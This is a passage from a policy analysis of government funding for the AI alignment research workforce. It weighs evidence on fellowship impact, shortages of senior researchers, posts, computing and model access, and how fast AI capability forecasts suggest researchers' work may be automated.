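Of the 17 programmes, only AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work in teams on a research project, has a published estimate of this kind from an outside assessor. The camp's organisers commissioned it from Arb Research, two of whose directors had attended the camp. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* covers 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp projects. The assessors then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers.

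They concluded that 5% to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. A camp for 100 people cost $60,000 to $300,000, or $6,000 to $60,000 for each of these researchers. In a separate survey, four people said the camp had been pivotal. If it wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't respond, only 1.6% of participants became researchers because of the camp, at a cost of about $37,000 to $187,000 each.

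All of these figures are below the $250,000 in the example, although the example assumes that 20% of fellows stay in the field and would not have done so without the fellowship. A programme that costs no more than $3,000 a place can be worth funding even if it has little effect on most participants. But the assessors had no comparison group either, and people who sign up for an AI safety camp may well publish on AI a few years later without it. One publication is also weak evidence that someone will remain a researcher.

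Clay found that more than 10% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, and one researcher told Arb that the camp had led to two rounds of MATS. If the camp and MATS each count that person as an additional researcher, they are counting the same person twice. The camp's low price is then only part of what it cost to train that researcher.

### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the last applicants to get in with those who just missed out. The main measure would be whether they were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which is often visible on public profiles. Because the decisions have already been made, the comparison avoids some objections to a lottery for places, such as Kidd's argument that MATS shouldn't accept even slightly worse fellows when AI may match human abilities within a few years.

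The 63 people on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026 are an obvious first comparison group for the 126 people with offers. Suppose 80% of those with offers are in the field 18 months later. If the additional share is 0.25, about 60% of the waiting list should be there, a gap of 20 percentage points. If it is 0.05, about 76% should be, a gap of 4 points. With groups this small, chance could move the gap by about 14 points in either direction, so one cohort would give only a rough answer. Three cohorts of the same size would reduce that to about 8 points, enough to tell a share of 0.25 from one of 0.05.

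Mentors ranked the people with offers above those on the waiting list, so the gap between the two groups would probably overstate MATS's effect somewhat. But if most people on the waiting list joined the Astra or Anthropic fellowships instead, MATS would seem to make little difference even if fellowships as a whole made a large one. The study would need to record who joined other fellowships, and it would work better if several programmes combined their data.

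It would also measure the effect on borderline applicants, while MATS expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people. Those people may produce the most valuable research, but they are the most likely to find a job without help. For a funder deciding whether to pay for 20 more places, the borderline applicants are the right ones to study.

Competition for jobs is a more serious problem when comparing fellows with people on the waiting list. If a fellow gets a job that someone on the waiting list would otherwise have filled, the gap between the two groups widens, but the number of researchers in the field stays the same. Thomas-Walters points out that only employers can say whether they would have found someone equally good, and hardly any programme has asked them.

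## What alignment research is short of

Alignment research may be short of newcomers, experienced people to supervise them, paid posts, or computing power and access to AI models, and a government should spend its money differently in each case. A fellow who gets a job may add a researcher to the field or only displace another applicant, depending on which of these is scarce.

### Newcomers

In September 2025, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These totals come from staff estimates for some 115 organisations and are probably too low. They leave out many academics who study alignment without calling it that. One Berkeley research centre was estimated to have 10 people, but a member put the number at 18. Anthropic was estimated to have 40 technical safety researchers, but it has hired about 70 people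 from its fellowship alone.

The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year, which would add roughly 130 people by September 2026. MATS hired a contractor to do a fuller count in spring 2026, and the contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) explains why the total is hard to determine. For example, one funder appeared in senior roles at four organisations, and a charity for young researchers devotes perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort to AI. The notes don't give the totals, which the contractor expected MATS to publish later in the year.

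The supply of newcomers is large by comparison. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. If 80% stayed, roughly the share Clay found among earlier fellows, at least 1,600 people would join a field that employed about 1,100 in 2025. Some fellows will be part-time or on their second fellowship. Even so, either the field is growing much faster than it used to, or most fellowships place far fewer people than the best-known ones.

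Applicants outnumber places many times over. MATS had five times as many applicants in summer 2026 as in winter 2023–24, when its stipend was $4,800 a month. The stipend for autumn 2026 is only $5,000. A shortage of people willing to do entry-level work at current pay therefore seems unlikely.

Acceptance rates exaggerate the surplus, though. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the review, but the same people apply to several. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes one applicant doing this. If 1,000 people all apply to the same ten programmes, and each programme has 30 places, each accepts 3% of its applicants, but up to 30% of the people get a place.

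The review also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Good applicants may be scarce, but applications are a poor guide to how fellows will perform, so programmes may be turning away people who would have done well. MATS, which was short of money in winter 2023–24, described the applicants it had narrowly rejected as generally quite talented.

Newcomers with particular skills do seem to be in demand. Nearly half of the AI company jobs advertised by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, required information security skills, according to the review. Few programmes prepare people for that work. A retraining grant for security engineers would make sense even if there were too many young machine learning researchers.

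### Experienced researchers and managers

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said technical research is mainly short of senior people who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations with money to hire therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and they rely heavily on references from researchers they trust because a bad hire would do too much harm.

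Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. The field can supervise only 300 juniors, so if a government trains 600, half of them will have nobody to work under. If a junior takes five years to become senior, at best about 60 will become senior each year, even if the government doubles the number of fellowships.

A short fellowship can't speed up this process much. The people MATS interviewed wanted researchers who can pick a promising question, judge how large a project should be and decide what to drop, without constant guidance. They said three months was often too short even to tell whether a fellow could work independently or only did well under close supervision. After MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, fellows rated their own research judgement 1.35 points higher on a ten-point scale. That gain is worthwhile, but it isn't enough to prepare a graduate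 student to lead a team.

Employers in most fields would like more experienced applicants, and interviews can't show how much they would pay for them. The sources are also less independent than they look. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* describes shortages of research managers, executives, founders and mid-career professionals. It is based on a conversation with Kidd of MATS, although 80,000 Hours had heard similar things from other leaders. The 2026 review also relies heavily on MATS and includes a warning about this.

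The number of mentors at MATS has grown much faster than the number of fellows. About 20 people mentored its 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, and each group of about 120 fellows now has about 100 mentors. Some mentors may share fellows, and others may take only one so that they can keep up their own research, but the growth still shows that the supply of people willing to mentor is far from fixed.

Research managers could free up mentors' time. 80,000 Hours points out that these managers don't have to be great researchers, so experienced project managers or executive coaches could do the job after learning about the field. But the benefit may be modest. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor at MATS reported gaining four productive hours from the programme's research managers and valued their help at $3,000.

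A funder can also recruit people who are already senior elsewhere. Larkin's list of programmes includes a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, lasting six weeks to six months, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. A security expert who has managed a team for ten years already knows how to manage people, but still has to learn about AI safety.

### Paid posts

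Some larger organisations told MATS that they could have supervised more people but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring. If every employer were in that position, the elasticity of demand would be zero, and training would help the field only if the fellows were better than the applicants they displaced.

Project grants can create posts, and the Alignment Project's 800 applications for about 60 grants suggest that many people would use them. But somebody has to choose the projects, and the review cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total is $300 million, each handles an average of $5 million to $10 million a year. Hazell says grantmaking teams are so stretched that they often leave promising opportunities unfunded.

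More money from charities won't help much if nobody has time to give it away. A government may be in a better position, because its research agencies already have staff, reviewers and payment systems. But it would still need reviewers who understand alignment, who would come from the same small group of senior researchers. The review estimates that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of charitable funding for AI safety. A government could start with the whole categories of projects that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund.

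Training can also create posts if some of the people trained start organisations. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have done so, according to the review. If 10 of 100 fellows start organisations and two of those grow to 15 people each, the programme has added 30 posts, as long as the new organisations don't take grants that others would have received. The review found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, and its guess is that people start at most a few dozen organisations a year. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, which should eventually provide better evidence.

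### Holding people against company pay

AI companies can make university posts hard to fill by paying more. Anthropic pays its temporary fellows the equivalent of about $200,000 a year, and its permanent researchers presumably earn more. An NSF graduate fellow receives $37,000. Some charities try to narrow the gap. The Cooperative AI Foundation offers its highest-ranked students up to $40,000 a year extra for living expenses, for up to three years (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*).

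A student who could combine the full top-up with an NSF stipend would have $77,000 a year, $123,000 less than Anthropic's fellows. Closing that gap for 100 students would cost $12.3 million a year. A government could afford this and might not need to close the whole gap, since many scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their work.

But companies can raise their offers. Safe Superintelligence, an AI company that publishes almost nothing about its work, had raised $3 billion and had an estimated 50 employees when MATS's contractor looked it up, or $60 million per employee. Much of that will presumably pay for computing, but a university still can't outbid a company with so much money per employee.

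A researcher who leaves a university for a company's alignment team is still doing alignment research, so a government that matches the company's pay to keep them doesn't increase the total amount of research. It may preserve research that is independent of the companies, and a professor who stays can keep supervising students. The case for matching pay is therefore much stronger for a professor with five doctoral students than for a postdoc with none.

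Fellowships are poorly suited to keeping researchers at universities because they usually end just when a company is most likely to make an offer. A long project grant that pays for a permanent research post would work better, provided the university is allowed to pay more than its usual salary.

### Computing and access to models

Suppose a university lab pays ten researchers $150,000 a year each, and each needs $100,000 of computing a year to run experiments full-time. The lab has only $500,000 a year for computing, so it can run only half the experiments its researchers have time for. Hiring an eleventh researcher would add ideas but no experiments. Spending that $150,000 on computing instead would allow as many extra experiments as one and a half researchers could run full-time.

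How much computing researchers need depends on the kind of research they do. MATS's autumn 2026 fellows get more for computing than for living expenses. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000 and a computing budget that starts at £2,500. Pivotal also takes policy researchers, who may need little computing, and a mathematician working on alignment theory may need almost none.

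The organisations MATS interviewed didn't describe computing power as their main constraint. They suggested giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, but mostly so that fellows could practise the engineering that AI companies do. These interviews may understate the shortage, because staff at AI companies already have computing power that independent researchers often lack. There seems to be no survey that asks alignment researchers how much a lack of computing power delays their work.

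Money alone may not get researchers access to a company's models and internal data. MATS's interviewees said that outsiders can't study how to build safety measures into a commercial AI product, where each change can't make the product worse in other ways. Even outsiders with unusual access face limits on what they can share. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It could state its overall conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other AI developers.

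A government has much more influence over an AI company than a professor with a project grant does. It could require AI companies to give outside researchers access, either by law or as a condition of its contracts. This might cost little compared with salaries, though companies would reasonably want safeguards against leaks. If lack of access is the main limit on alignment research, neither fellowships nor project grants will help much until researchers have it.

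### Will the training finish in time?

Someone who starts a six-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2033, and by then AI may be doing much of the work they trained for.

METR measures AI progress partly by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A 12-week fellowship lasts about 480 working hours. If the trend continues, models will reach that length after

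log₂(480 / 27) × 3.6 ≈ 15 months

or in early 2028, when the doctoral student will have been studying for only a few months.

METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up the research that produces better AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

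The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions mainly because of that finding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that 2027 will probably bring an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

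These forecasts can change a lot in a short time. In August, even the group's most bullish forecaster gave only a 50% chance of such an AI researcher before 2029. That forecaster's model also gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as METR's findings imply. The group has also overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

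Speed matters even if a funder doesn't accept a particular date for when AI will take over researchers' work. Suppose a researcher would otherwise have a 20-year career, but each year there is a fixed chance that AI takes over the work they were trained for. The table shows how many useful years the funder can expect.

| Yearly chance that AI takes over the work | Researcher who can start now | Researcher who starts after a six-year doctorate |
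|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.8 years | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 4.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 2.0 years | 0.03 years |

The wait removes about a quarter of the benefit at 5% and about three-quarters at 20%. At 5%, a cheap doctorate could still be better value than an expensive recruit. Doctoral students also do research while they train, so the last column is somewhat too pessimistic. But education subsidies took about nine years to overtake research subsidies in the Danish model, and a funder who takes the higher rates seriously can't plan on waiting that long.

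The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though the group argues that companies and governments should slow it. If a government expects to cause a slowdown, long training becomes more valuable, because the people it trains will have time to use what they learned.

### Who will direct and check the work?

AI can also make some researchers more valuable. Suppose an alignment project takes 100 hours, of which 20 go into choosing the question, planning the experiment and checking the results. If AI does the other 80 hours of work, a researcher who is good at those three tasks can lead five projects in the time one used to take. Employers would have much less reason to hire someone who could only do the work AI now does.

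Recent tests suggest that people still have an advantage in the first kind of work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by checking its answers automatically, but it may take years to learn whether someone chose a good research direction.

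In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to leave them to check alignment research on their own.

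This advantage may not last. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in Hong's tests. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported a best average of 65% for slightly older models. A funder that trains people to direct AI research is betting that the remaining gap will close slowly, or that society will still want people to check AI's work after it closes.

Employers had begun to change what they wanted before these results. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a MATS survey based on 31 interviews in early 2024, found that safety teams at the largest AI companies mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an established line of research. In the late 2025 interviews, such people were still in demand, but most of the technical organisations expected people who could open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two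 years. These organisations also expected to need fewer juniors within two to five years.

In programming, senior engineers notice when AI writes badly designed code and tell it what to fix, while juniors often accept the code, and somebody has to rewrite it later. But senior engineers learned to spot bad code partly by writing a lot of it themselves. If employers stop hiring juniors because AI does the junior work, fewer people will get that practice, and the shortage of senior people could get worse.

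A government could pay for junior posts that employers no longer want to fund, where people learn by checking AI's work under an experienced researcher. This would be a training subsidy even if the money came as a project grant. It would also take up supervisors' already scarce time, so it makes more sense if AI progresses slowly enough for the juniors to become senior researchers.

### What to buy and what to measure

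The four shortages call for different spending, and each should leave different traces in hiring.

| What is scarce | What a government should pay for | What it would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Fellowships and retraining grants | Junior posts stay empty and starting pay rises |
| Senior people | Moves by experienced scientists and managers from other fields | Senior posts stay empty while juniors compete for places |
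| Posts | Project grants and money for new organisations | Good candidates at every level can't find work |
| Computing or access | Computing credits and access agreements with AI companies | Employed researchers have experiments they can't run |

For technical research, the evidence best fits a shortage of senior people. Young applicants are plentiful, and organisations with money say they can't find supervisors. But most of that evidence comes from one organisation's interviews, and some employers have frozen hiring for other reasons. There is too little published evidence to tell what policy work is short of.

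Better data would be cheap to collect. A government could ask every alignment organisation it funds to report when it advertised each post, when it filled it, what it paid and, most usefully, how many of the applicants it rejected were good enough to hire. Training one more candidate for junior posts adds almost nothing if organisations usually reject five good applicants per post, but may well add a researcher if they usually reject none.

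A government can't detect a shortage of computing power by counting vacancies, because a lab that lacks computing power may not advertise any posts. It could instead offer computing credits to a random selection of applicant labs and see whether they complete more research than the other applicants. It could also ask labs that study commercial models which projects they dropped because a company refused access.

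The figures would go out of date quickly. MATS did its interviews a year before METR's latest results. A government that used the interviews to plan a six-year training programme would be assuming that employers in 2033 will want what they wanted in 2025.
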